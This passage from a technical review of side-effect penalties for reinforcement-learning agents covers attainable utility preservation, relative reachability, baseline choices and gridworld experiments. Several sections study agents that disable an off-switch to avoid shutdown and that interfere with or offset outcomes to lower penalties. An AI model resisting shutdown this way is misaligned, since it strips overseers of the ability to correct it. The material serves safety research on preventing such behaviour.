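Early in training, the penalties are wrong because the auxiliary values are still inaccurate. Suppose the robot has γ = 0.9, its tables start at zero, and it repeatedly does nothing while the vase is whole. Its vase entry for the no-op rises from 0 to 1, then 1.9, then 2.71. After ten updates the entry is 6.5, so breaking the vase appears to lose 5.5 instead of 9. The entry takes 44 updates to come within 1% of its true value of 10. At γ = 0.996, coming within 1% takes about 1,150 updates. Turner and colleagues got worse results as γ came very close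 to 1, which they attribute to this growing need for experience.

### Why the tables converge

The reward for the AUP table depends on 30 other tables that are still changing, but Turner and colleagues showed that the AUP table still converges to the correct values with probability 1. Their proof builds on the standard convergence theorem for Q-learning, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out for an MDP with finitely many states and actions and bounded rewards. The theorem also requires that the agent try every action in every state infinitely often, and that the learning rates α for each state-action pair have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. Learning rates of 1 on the first visit, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third and so on meet the condition on the sums. The infinite sum lets the agent correct any initial error, and the finite sum of squares makes random fluctuations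 die out.

The argument has three steps:

1. Each auxiliary reward function is fixed, so the theorem applies to its table directly. Once every entry in all n tables is within ε/2n of its true value, the penalty is within ε of its own, because it contains two entries from each table.
2. Turner and colleagues assume that the scale converges to a positive number. The ratio of penalty to scale then converges too, and so does R_AUP.
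3. An error of δ in the reward at every step changes a Q-value by at most δ/(1 − γ). Once R_AUP is within ε(1 − γ)/2 of its limit, the error in the reward therefore shifts the AUP values by at most ε/2. Q-learning's own error eventually falls below ε/2 as well, so the total is below ε.

At γ = 0.996, getting the AUP values within 1 of the truth in this way requires a reward accurate to 0.002.

The experiments use a constant α of 1, which does not satisfy the condition on learning rates because its squares add up to infinity. This matters little in the gridworlds, where transitions are deterministic and the agent has no randomness to average out. The requirement to try every action in every state infinitely often is harder to meet outside a simulator. An agent can't break the same vase twice, so it can meet this requirement only if someone restores the world after each episode. Convergence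 means that the agent ends up with the values the formula defines, which doesn't show that the final policy is safe.

### Training in larger environments

Tables of Q-values are impractical when there are billions of states, as in SafeLife. This video game is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent moves among the cells and can create or destroy them. Random rewards for individual states don't work in SafeLife either, because the agent would need an enormous amount of experience to learn their Q-values. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner and colleagues therefore derived the auxiliary reward from the game's images.

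They also simplified the formula to

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) × (|Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|).

This averages the change over the auxiliary functions and leaves out the scale, so λ has to account for the units of the auxiliary rewards. Doubling those rewards now doubles the penalty, and a λ from SafeLife isn't comparable with the 0.67 used in the gridworlds. By default, Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary function, so the penalty simplifies to λ|Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)|.

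Training takes five million steps in three stages.

**Building the auxiliary reward (100,000 steps).** The agent acts at random, splitting its steps equally between the training environments (usually eight), and saves the images it sees. Turner and colleagues shrink these images, reduce them to brightness values, and use them to train a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses each image into a few numbers and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from them. Here the encoder compresses each image into just one number, which becomes the auxiliary reward, and nobody chooses what that number measures.

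**Learning the auxiliary Q-function (1 million steps).** An agent learns to maximise the encoder's number. Turner and colleagues train it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. They modify PPO so that the network estimates a Q-value for each action, and they freeze the network after training.

A new agent, the AUP agent, learns the actual task with PPO over 3.9 million steps. At each step, the frozen network provides Q-values for the chosen action and for the no-op, and the agent's reward is the game's reward minus λ times the difference between the two Q-values. λ rises steadily from 0.001 to 0.1. If it were high from the start, the agent could settle on doing nothing before it had learned to earn any reward.

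Turner and colleagues also tried a version without an autoencoder. It gives each pixel of the shrunken image a random weight and uses the weighted sum as the auxiliary reward. Since there is no encoder to train, the auxiliary Q-function trains for the first million steps and the AUP agent trains for the other four million.

Freezing the network gives the AUP agent a fixed penalty to learn from, whereas in the tabular version the penalty keeps changing. But freezing also makes errors in the auxiliary Q-values permanent. The network learned from the states the auxiliary agent visited, so its estimates may be poor in states that only the AUP agent visits. The convergence proof doesn't rule out such errors because it covers tables, not neural networks. Separate training also takes longer. An average run needs 8 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 6 for PPO without a penalty. Turner and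 colleagues suggest training both parts at once, or having the agent learn the difference from the no-op directly instead of learning two Q-values.

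## What the agent's action is compared with

A penalty for change needs a reference point, such as the no-op in AUP's formula. Krakovna and colleagues call this the baseline. They treat it as a separate choice from the deviation measure, which turns the difference from the baseline into a number. They found in experiments that a badly chosen baseline can make an agent cause harm that it would have no reason to cause without a penalty.

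### Three baselines

Suppose a robot moves a chair on its first step, a person eats an apple on the third, and the robot is now on its fifth. Designers could compare the present state of the room with any of these:

- the starting state, in which the chair is in its old place and the apple is uneaten;
- the inaction baseline, which is how the room would look now if the robot had never acted (the chair in its old place, the apple eaten);
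- the stepwise inaction baseline, which is how the room would look now if the robot had done nothing on its latest step only (the chair in its new place, the apple eaten).

With the starting state as the baseline, the robot still receives a penalty for both the chair and the apple. With the inaction baseline, it still receives a penalty for only the chair. With the stepwise baseline, it received a penalty for the chair only once, on the first step.

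Turner and colleagues, who introduced the stepwise version for AUP, link each baseline to an assumption about how the world comes to suit the correct reward function. The starting-state baseline assumes that people had already arranged everything well when the agent arrived. The inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will arrange things well if left alone. The stepwise baseline assumes that people keep rearranging things in response to the agent's actions, which is probably the most realistic of the three assumptions for a home or a factory.

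A baseline describes the default outcome, which may be bad. It is used only to filter out changes that the agent didn't cause, as in Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper on future tasks.

### The starting state and the sushi

If the baseline is the starting state, the robot can lower its penalty by snatching the apple before the person eats it. This is interference, where an agent lowers its penalty by stopping a process it did not start. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper gives a formal test for it. The test removes the task reward, leaving only the side-effect term. If some policy then does better than doing nothing, the agent has an incentive to interfere.

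The earlier paper had tested for this behaviour in a gridworld called Sushi. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. Stepping into the dish's square takes the sushi off the belt, but the agent can reach the goal just as quickly without doing so. Krakovna and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with each combination of baseline and deviation measure. They scored the agents' behaviour on a scale hidden from the agents, where 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one.

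With the starting-state baseline, agents using AUP's deviation measure scored 0 because they took the person's food off the belt. Agents using relative reachability, which averages how much harder states have become to reach, scored 0 for the same reason. With either inaction baseline, agents using either measure scored close to 1, since the person eats the sushi in the baseline too. A third measure, based only on how hard it is to return to the baseline state, did not cause interference even with the starting-state baseline. The agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so this penalty is always at its maximum and doesn't affect its choices.

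The two routes in Sushi are equally long, so even a tiny penalty decides between them, and the test shows the direction of the incentive but not its strength. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so it sometimes took the sushi by chance. The 2020 version is a tougher test of the incentive's strength because the agent has to take a longer route to interfere. An agent that earned extra reward for keeping future tasks possible, with no baseline to filter those tasks, still took the longer route in every episode, but never did so with an inaction baseline. When a neural network estimated the extra reward, the baseline reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode.

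### The inaction baseline and the rescued vase

The inaction baseline causes a different problem in a second gridworld, Vase. The conveyor belt now carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline on every step for the rest of the 20-step episode.

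Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each of those steps, there is no discounting, and 18 steps are left after the rescue. If the agent leaves the vase where it is safe, its total is 50 − 18 = 32. If it puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks three steps later, its total is 50 − 3 = 47. Undoing one's own effects to return to the baseline is called offsetting, and here it destroys the vase that the designers rewarded the agent for saving.

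AUP's standard measure led to this behaviour, and so did most versions of relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300 for every combination and kept whichever scored best, so bad tuning can't explain the failures. The versions that avoided the behaviour had no discounting and ignored gains. Because the agent could always put the vase back, taking it off didn't count as a loss under these versions, and there was no penalty to offset. A discounted version of AUP's measure that ignores gains also avoided offsetting some of the time, which Krakovna and colleagues attributed to convergence problems in training.

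With the stepwise baseline, every measure did well in Vase. The agent is penalized for the rescue once, on the step that earns the reward, and from then on the baseline includes an intact vase. Turner and colleagues got matching results in their five gridworlds, where AUP interfered when given the starting-state baseline and offset its rescue when given the inaction baseline.

The stepwise baseline has remained popular. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, a 2025 paper on altruistic agents, adopts it for two of Turner and colleagues' reasons: the agent isn't penalized repeatedly for a single action, and doing nothing is never penalized.

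### Delayed effects

The stepwise baseline avoids offsetting because it treats everything the agent did before the latest step as given. For the same reason, it can easily miss harm that takes time to appear. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. When it later hits the ground, it would have broken whether or not the agent acted on that step.

Turner and colleagues work through a more worrying case. An agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within its first two steps, and the only auxiliary reward function gives 1 for each step on which the agent is running. They put the value of disabling the switch on the first step at 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at γ = 0.996. Doing nothing twice would lead to shutdown, which is worth 0. But a Q-value assumes that the agent acts optimally after the first action, and the optimal policy for this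 auxiliary function is to disable the switch on the second step. They therefore put the value of the no-op at γ/(1 − γ), or 249, and the penalty for disabling the switch is

1/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 − γ) = 1,

instead of the 250 that a comparison with shutdown would give. Even 1 may be too much. The agent is still running while it waits, so on a strict reading of the reward function the two values are equal and the penalty is zero. If the agent waited until the second step, doing nothing really would lead to shutdown and the penalty would be large, so it does better to disable the switch at once.

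The usual fix is an inaction rollout. The agent uses a model of its environment to simulate taking the action and then doing nothing, and to simulate doing nothing throughout. It then compares the attainable utilities at the end of the two simulations. In the off-switch example, the agent is still running at the end of the first simulation but has been shut down by the end of the second, so the penalty is the full 250.

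Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single moment, the ninth time step, which would miss a vase that breaks on the tenth. Krakovna and colleagues instead use a weighted average over all future steps,

(1 − γ) × (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …),

where V₀, V₁ and so on are the attainable utilities along the rollout. Take an auxiliary reward of 1 per step for an intact vase, with γ = 0.9, and suppose the agent puts the vase on a belt from which it will fall in two steps. Until then the agent could still grab it, so V₀ and V₁ are both 10, and all later values are 0. The average is 0.1 × (10 + 9) = 1.9, compared with 10 if the agent leaves the vase alone. The penalty is therefore based on a loss of 8.1, whereas a comparison of V₀ alone would show no loss. If the vase took 20 steps to fall, the loss would be about 1.2.

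Rollouts require a model that predicts what happens when the agent does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model. The version of AUP that learns only from experience has no model, and it disabled the switch in Turner and colleagues' tests.

Rollouts can also penalize an agent for accidents that it would actually prevent. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. The simulated agent does nothing after take-off, so it can't prepare to land, and the penalty may include the damage from a fall. They suggest that the simulated agent follow its real current policy instead. It could then prepare to land, but the penalty would depend on a policy that is still adapting to the penalty.

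### When doing nothing is dangerous

All these comparisons with inaction rely on inaction being harmless. This is reasonable for a cleaning robot but not for a car on a motorway, which crashes if nobody steers. The problem is especially serious for the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with letting go of the wheel at that moment. Lindner and colleagues point out that the other inaction baseline fails too if the agent takes over from a human driver when the car is already moving.

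Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where the default outcome is always a crash. If the agent spills coffee on the seats, the simulated futures with and without the spill both end in a crash, so the spill doesn't affect the comparison and the agent receives no penalty for it.

AUP can also penalize the steering itself. Suppose an auxiliary reward function gives 1 per step while the car is undamaged, γ is 0.9, and the car is so close to a bend that one missed step makes a crash certain. The agent can achieve a discounted return of 10 if it steers and close to 0 if it does nothing. AUP penalizes gains as well as losses, so steering round the bend incurs a large penalty and crashing incurs none.

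A safer default policy would solve this, but it has to be designed. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road", but admit that such a policy is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues consider having experts design the policy, which takes time and isn't always feasible. Turner proposed training a "dumber" policy to represent what normally happens, and comparing the agent's actions with that policy's at each step. This proposal appears in the comments on *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), which Krakovna posted on the forum LessWrong under the name Vika.

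In the same discussion, a reader asked why the agent couldn't compare the next state with the current one. This would count a crash as a big change even if the crash was the default. Turner liked the idea but thought it would give the agent a strong incentive to avoid being shut down. A running agent would lose nearly all its attainable utility if it were switched off, so it would be penalized heavily for allowing that.

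### Closing the door

The stepwise baseline removes every incentive to offset, including some that designers would want to keep. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent that has to go to the shop opens the front door to leave. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts that the vase will break, and the agent receives a penalty. This penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving adds no further penalty, and the agent goes to the shop without closing the door. AUP would even penalize it for closing the door, because that saves a vase that would otherwise break. The inaction baseline gives the right incentive here. If the agent had stayed at home and done nothing, the vase would be intact, so the agent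 lowers its penalty by closing the door.

In a higher-stakes version from Krakovna's post, a car must accelerate to reach its destination and then keeps its speed by default. Further on, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. Once the car has accelerated, it will hit the pedestrian if the agent does nothing, so the stepwise baseline gives the agent no incentive to brake.

The open door differs from the rescued vase because the agent opened the door only to get to the shop, whereas keeping the vase intact was its objective. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend going back to the inaction baseline, which allows offsetting, and using the task reward to protect the effects that matter. In Vase, the agent would receive a reward of 1 for every step on which the vase is whole, and would lose later rewards by putting it back on the belt.

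Lindner and colleagues have three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore any harm that comes with the finished task. Many tasks have no clear finishing point. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after the task is done has a reason to resist being switched off.

Krakovna also mentions another fix for tasks that rarely give rewards, which is to restart the inaction baseline from the last state in which the agent earned one. This handles both examples. After the agent rescues the vase, the baseline restarts with the vase off the belt. On the way to the shop, the agent hasn't earned a reward yet, so the baseline is still the house with its door shut. But if a task gives a reward at every step, the baseline also restarts at every step, which makes it the stepwise baseline.

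In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) look for a compromise based on time. Their agent would choose a plan for the next several steps and compare its result with doing nothing over the same period. It would have a reason to close a door it had just opened, but not to undo something it did long ago that people may now rely on. It could still take a vase off the belt and put it back within that period, and it would not count harm that appears afterwards.

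A 2022 proposal by Charlie Griffin and colleagues penalizes the agent for moving further from the baseline and offsets earlier penalties when it moves closer. If dₜ is the distance at step t, the penalty for that step is γdₜ₊₁ − dₜ. When these penalties are discounted and added up over an episode of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel. The distance is zero at the start, so the total is γ^T × d_T, which depends only on the distance at the end. The agent can therefore open the door without a net penalty if it undoes the effects before the episode ends. With an inaction baseline, though, the rescued vase still counts as a deviation at the end, so the agent has a reason to break it.

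Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph to determine which effects the agent may offset. The graph has a node for each feature of the world and an arrow from each cause to its effects. The designers mark the goal, and the agent may offset anything that isn't downstream of it. The vase's survival is a consequence of the rescue, so the agent must not undo it. The open door is a cause of reaching the shop, not a consequence, so the agent may close it.

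This gets both examples right, but someone must supply the graph, and the proposal covers only tasks with a distinct goal state. It would also protect consequences that nobody wants. If the goal is to switch on a fan and the fan blows papers off a desk, the flying papers are downstream of the goal, so the agent would have no incentive to catch them. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues left open how to extend the proposal to other tasks, and no later side-effect method seems to have used it.

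### Chaotic environments

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow into large ones. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger, which could change the weather, delay a conception by seconds and so cause a different person to be born. An agent that compared the actual future with the one in which it did nothing would find large differences after almost any action. It would never act if the penalty weight were high. If the weight were low, it might cause serious harm, because the penalty for that harm might be no larger than for ordinary changes in the weather.

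Better predictions make this worse. AUP's Q-values are averages over whatever the agent's model treats as random, so a robot wouldn't be penalized for changing the weather if it can't forecast it, but might be if its physics model is accurate enough. Lindner and colleagues note that limiting the model would be a poor solution, since the agent needs good predictions to avoid side effects. Describing the world in coarser terms helps only partly, because a coarse description would still include a storm.

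They suggest comparing probabilities instead of individual futures, an idea they take from Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow whether or not a robot crosses the room. Detailed simulations of the two cases might show rain in one and sunshine in the other, but the probability of rain is the same in both, so crossing the room has no measured impact on the weather. If the robot smashes a vase on the way, the probability that the vase will be whole tomorrow drops from nearly 1 to 0.

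However, comparing probabilities can miss what the agent itself caused. In an appendix to the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and it should not break the vase in the others. Suppose an agent always stops the person, then breaks the vase itself 10% of the time. The vase survives 90% of the time, as it would have without the agent, so comparing probabilities shows no side effect. Krakovna and colleagues therefore want to compare the agent's behaviour with the specific course of events that would have happened without it, holding all chance events fixed, but they don't know how to do that outside a simulator.

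Later work has developed parts of both ideas for other purposes. *Look Back* (2026) trains models to predict how an agent's observations would have changed under a different action, and uses them to separate the effects of the action from luck. The aim is to make learning more efficient, but a penalty that compares specific futures would need the same kind of prediction. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) averages over possible worlds to calculate the value that people could expect if nobody deployed the agent. An agent that does worse than this has done harm on balance. The paper uses this value to judge an agent's performance under the correct reward function, not to penalize the agent during training.

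In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no side-effect penalty based on comparing probabilities. Naiff and Goel still discussed the idea only as a proposal in their 2023 review, and there appears to have been no working version since.

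## Which changes the penalty counts

After choosing a baseline, designers need a deviation measure. They must decide which abilities it tracks and whether it counts gains in those abilities as well as losses.

### Unreachability

The simplest measure depends on how hard it would be for the agent to get from its current state s to the baseline state s′. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

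R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γ^N under any policy,

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y. If y is certainly five steps away and γ is 0.9, its reachability is 0.9^5, or about 0.59. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already in y and 0 if it can never get there. At γ = 1, distance stops mattering, and reachability is the highest possible probability of ever arriving. The unreachability measure is then

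d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′).

This penalty reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent can't get back to the baseline, so an agent that knocks over a shelf of a hundred vases incurs the same penalty as one that breaks a single vase. Barnett (2019) points out in *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* that in a complex environment every action is in some sense irreversible. The penalty would then always be 1 and give the agent no guidance.

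Krakovna and colleagues tested for this weakness in Box, a gridworld from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a set of small environments for testing safety. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal square. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for good. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box to the right and could still push it back later. Pushing it back would leave the agent on the other side of the box, so the agent can't restore the exact starting state after either push. Both pushes incur the maximum penalty of 1, so the agent has no reason to take the longer path.

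The agents received a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each move. On a scale where 1 means the agent took the longer path and 0 means the box ended up in the corner, agents without a penalty scored 0, as did agents with the unreachability penalty, whichever baseline they used. Agents with the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored close to 1 with every baseline.

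The unreachability penalty was stuck at its maximum, which also explains why it didn't cause interference in Sushi. DeepMind Safety Research's *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* says it avoided interference "arguably, for the wrong reason."

### Relative reachability

To make the penalty grow with the damage, Krakovna and colleagues look at every state the agent might want to reach, and not only the baseline. Relative reachability is

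d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × the sum over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where |S| is the number of states. Each term is the amount by which x has become harder to reach than it would be from the baseline. If x has become easier to reach, the term is zero.

In the paper's worked example, an agent can do nothing except break two vases, so the four states are both vases whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. At γ = 1, the agent can initially reach all four. After it breaks the first vase, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 2/4. If it breaks the second vase too, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 3/4. Unreachability would be 1 in both cases. In Box, an agent that pushes the box into the corner can no longer reach any state in which the box is elsewhere, so it loses many more states than it would by pushing the box to the right.

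But the penalty doesn't grow evenly. With a hundred vases, an agent that has broken k of them can still reach a fraction 2^(−k) of the original states, so its penalty is 1 − 2^(−k). The first vase adds 0.5 and the first ten add 0.999, which leaves less than 0.001 for the other ninety. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps based on human feedback, and the right weights would make the penalty grow evenly. If only the hundred states with exactly one whole vase counted, breaking a vase would make one of them unreachable and add 0.01 to the penalty. But choosing those weights requires knowing that vases matter.

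Reachability also measures only how many steps the agent needs to reach a state. A state one step away counts as close even if that step would incur a large negative reward.

### Attainable utility and the general form

The attainable utility measure replaces the states with a set of n reward functions:

d(s; s′) = (1/n) × the sum over the reward functions of |Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)|.

This is AUP's penalty written for states instead of actions, and it takes an average where AUP divides by the scale. If each of the hundred vases has its own reward function, every broken vase adds the same amount to the penalty.

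Krakovna and colleagues treat both measures as members of one family, which they call value-difference measures:

d(s; s′) = the sum over x of w_x × f(V_x(s′) − V_x(s)).

| | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of value x | All states | A chosen set of reward functions |
| Value V_x | Reachability of state x | Attainable utility under reward function x |
| Weight w_x | 1 / number of states | 1 / number of reward functions |
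| Summary function f | Losses only: max(difference, 0) | All changes: absolute value |

Designers can choose f independently of the rest, so they can use relative reachability with all changes or attainable utility with losses only.

Turner and colleagues describe relative reachability as a special case of their method. It uses one reward function for each state, which gives 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise, and it counts only losses. The agent can also collect each reward at most once per episode, so the attainable utility is the expected γ^N, which is the reachability of the state. Without that last condition, states that the agent can stay in would count for more. At γ = 0.9, a corner where a robot can stand forever would be worth 10, while a moment when a ball is in mid-air would be worth only 1. Turner and colleagues approximated the condition in their experiments by capping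 each value at 1.

Unreachability is nearly a special case too. Naiff and Goel note that it resembles attainable utility with a single reward function, which rewards the agent for reaching the baseline state and so changes whenever the baseline does. Once the agent's first irreversible action has made the baseline unreachable, further damage adds nothing to the penalty.

### Why a fall in empowerment is a poor substitute

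Empowerment also measures an agent's options, but Krakovna and colleagues object that penalizing any fall in it relative to the baseline would miss side effects in which the agent exchanges one option for another. An agent that destroys one of its eight options and creates a different one still has 3 bits of empowerment, so it incurs no penalty. In their example, an agent replaces the sushi on the conveyor belt with a vase. The agent's empowerment could stay the same, so it might incur no penalty when the vase then breaks.

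Relative reachability avoids this problem because it sets each gain to zero before adding up the losses, so a new option can't make up for a lost one. AUP's measure counts the exchange twice, once as a loss and once as a gain. Turner and colleagues separately object that empowerment depends too much on how designers encode the agent's actions.

### The future-task reward

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues calculate the reward for staying able to do future tasks as follows. At each step, the current task ends with probability 1 − γ, and a new task starts from whatever state the agent has left behind. Each possible task i consists of reaching one goal state and has probability F(i). While the current task is still going on, the agent earns an extra reward of

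β × (1 − γ) × the sum over all tasks of F(i) × Vᵢ(s),

where Vᵢ(s) is the reachability of task i's goal from the current state and β sets the importance of later tasks. In a state that ends the current task, the factor 1 − γ becomes 1. Krakovna and colleagues give every goal state the same probability. They expect these simple tasks to cover more complex ones, since an agent that keeps each of two vases whole can also do a task that needs both. If the only possible later task were to return to the starting state, the formula would reward reversibility and nothing else.

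To remove this version's incentive to interfere, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a second agent that starts the new task from the baseline state, and give the reward only once both agents have reached the goal. If the real agent needs N steps and the imagined one needs N′, the value of the task is the expectation of γ^max(N, N′).

In a world without randomness, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability. With γ = 0.9, a goal that is five steps from the baseline state but eight from the agent's has a future-task value of 0.9^8, or 0.43, and a relative reachability penalty of 0.9^5 − 0.9^8, or 0.16. The two always add up to 0.9^5, or 0.59, which the agent can't change, so raising one lowers the other. If the agent is only two steps from the goal, the value is still 0.59 because the agent has to wait for its imaginary counterpart to arrive, so it gets no credit for being closer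 than the baseline state.

The proof that this removes the incentive to interfere also assumes a world without randomness. Suppose the agent does nothing, so its state and the baseline state have the same prospects, and N and N′ are each independently 1 or 3 with equal probability. Relative reachability is then zero. The future-task value is about 0.77, but it would rise to 0.81 if the agent made sure it could always reach the goal in one step, so the agent can earn more by interfering than by doing nothing.

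Krakovna and colleagues compared their reward with a reward for reversibility in Box and in two versions of Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. In the Sokoban versions, the agent has to collect two or three coins, and it can reach them faster by pushing the boxes into places where they get stuck. Collected coins disappear, so the agent can't return to the starting state however carefully it treats the boxes.

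| Average side effects per episode | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra reward | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility reward | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future-task reward, exact | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| Future-task reward, neural network | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility reward made no difference in any of the three environments. The exact future-task reward prevented every side effect where computing it was feasible, while the neural network failed to prevent roughly a quarter to a third of them.

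### Losses or all changes

The main dispute about deviation measures is whether an agent should be penalized for becoming more able to do things. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody minds if an agent gets better at pursuing the correct reward function. They count gains because the designers must also remain able to correct the agent. In the earlier off-switch example, an agent that avoids shutdown gains 250 in attainable utility. The penalty is zero if it counts only losses and 250 if it counts all changes.

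Krakovna and colleagues tested both variants in a gridworld from Turner and colleagues' paper. In this gridworld, the episode ends before the agent reaches its goal unless the agent disables an off-switch. The table shows which agents disabled the switch.

| Deviation measure | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | No | No |
| Relative reachability, losses only | No | Yes |
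| Relative reachability, all changes | No | No |
| Attainable utility, losses only | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, all changes | No | No |

With the inaction baseline, the result depended on whether the penalty counted gains, and replacing states with reward functions made no difference. Turner and colleagues found the same pattern with their own agents. Those using relative reachability or a losses-only version of AUP disabled the switch, while those using standard AUP with inaction rollouts left it alone.

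The two papers report different results for the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues' agents all left the switch alone, probably because disabling it is irreversible, but Turner and colleagues' starting-state agent disabled it unless the penalty weight was above 1. The weights may explain the difference, since Krakovna and colleagues tried values up to 300 and kept the best, while Turner and colleagues used 0.67 by default. Krakovna and colleagues have no results for the stepwise baseline because their method of computing rollouts assumes a deterministic environment, and this environment is not deterministic.

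The protection also depends on how the environment represents shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues report that the pattern did not hold in another off-switch gridworld, where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. A stuck agent can still collect the auxiliary reward for the state it is stuck in, so it may gain much less by avoiding interruption.

A penalty that counts gains discourages improvements in ordinary tasks. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and discovers a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost. It should do so, but a penalty for all changes gives it a reason not to. A penalty for losses alone would at least leave the system indifferent. The size of a change is also a poor guide to harm on its own. If the penalty depends on the mass of the plant's waste, the system will prefer a little toxic waste to a lot of harmless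 oxygen.

Counting gains also raises the penalty for harmless movement. In the earlier example of a robot between two corners, counting only losses lowers the penalty from 1.385 to 0.656 for a harmless step, and from 10.385 to 9.656 for the same step through a vase. The penalty for breaking the vase is then about 15 times the penalty for the harmless step, instead of 7.5 times.

Theory hasn't settled which changes the penalty should count. In the 2022 paper about an assistant that learns its objective late, Turner and colleagues derived an objective that uses a signed difference, so gains earn credit and can cancel losses. They call the choice between signed differences, losses only and absolute values "more of an art than a science." They also tested AUP without the absolute value in two gridworlds. As written, that formula penalizes gains and rewards losses, which is the reverse of the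 derived objective. The agents still learned the same policies as with standard AUP, so these two gridworlds are evidently too simple to show which rule is better.

A more recent proposal keeps the absolute value but relies on it less. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate objectives in order of priority: deferring to people, preserving access to the off-switch, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. The off-switch objective is

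−|p − p′|,

where p and p′ are the agent's estimates, before and after its action, of the probability that the switch works. The low-impact objective averages similar differences over a set of auxiliary functions. Taken alone, the formula would penalize an agent as much for repairing a switch that had a 50% chance of working as for breaking it. This can't happen in the one-round game for which Nayebi first proves the agent corrigible, because the agent can only act, wait for a person or shut itself down.

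If separate objectives protect the off-switch, the low-impact objective doesn't need to count gains for that purpose, and designers could count only losses to avoid discouraging improvements. The remaining argument for counting gains is that an agent can become dangerously powerful without touching its off-switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

### The cost of computing each measure

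Exact relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states. A gridworld with 25 squares and ten breakable vases has 25 × 2^10 = 25,600 states, or about 655 million pairs. AUP with 30 auxiliary functions and five actions needs 30 × 25,600 × 5 = 3.84 million table entries, about 170 times fewer. Doubling the number of states doubles the size of AUP's tables but quadruples the number of pairs.

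Turner and colleagues expect AUP to scale better for this reason. However, the advantage comes from using few reward functions, and reachability methods can gain a similar advantage by using few goal states. Krakovna and colleagues approximated the future-task reward with a sample of ten tasks at a time. Their neural network takes a current state and a goal state and estimates how reachable the goal is, so it needs no table of state pairs. It ran on the three-coin puzzle at 0.2 seconds per episode, but was less reliable than the exact method on the smaller puzzles.

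In very large environments, an agent may never reach exactly the same state twice. Krakovna and colleagues therefore propose a version of reachability that gives partial credit for similar states, with a reward of e^(−δ) for being at distance δ from the goal state. Designers have to define the distance, and under a poor definition, a room with a broken vase could count as almost the same as one with a whole vase.

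AUP requires a similar judgement about which reward functions to include. Turner and colleagues suggest reusing what an agent learned on earlier tasks. Designers could train it to handle vases, then to clean, then to make products with the factory's equipment, and keep the Q-functions from all three tasks as auxiliary functions for a more ambitious task. The agent would then incur penalties for breaking vases, making messes and interfering with the equipment, without a list of forbidden actions. Lindner and colleagues reply that choosing value functions that cover everything people care about is still an open problem, and that designers can get these functions wrong just as they can the original reward.

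## Experiments with random auxiliary rewards

Choosing auxiliary rewards would be much easier if almost any choice worked. Turner and colleagues tested this idea by generating the rewards at random, first in five small gridworlds in 2019 and then in SafeLife, the game based on Conway's Game of Life, in 2020.

### Five gridworlds

Each gridworld has one task and one side effect.

| Gridworld | Task | Side effect |
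|---|---|---|
| Options | Reach a goal square | Pushing a crate into a corner for good |
| Damage | Reach a goal square | Bumping into a person who paces back and forth |
| Correction | Reach a goal square | Disabling an off-switch |
| Offset | Save a vase from the end of a conveyor belt | Putting the vase back on the belt |
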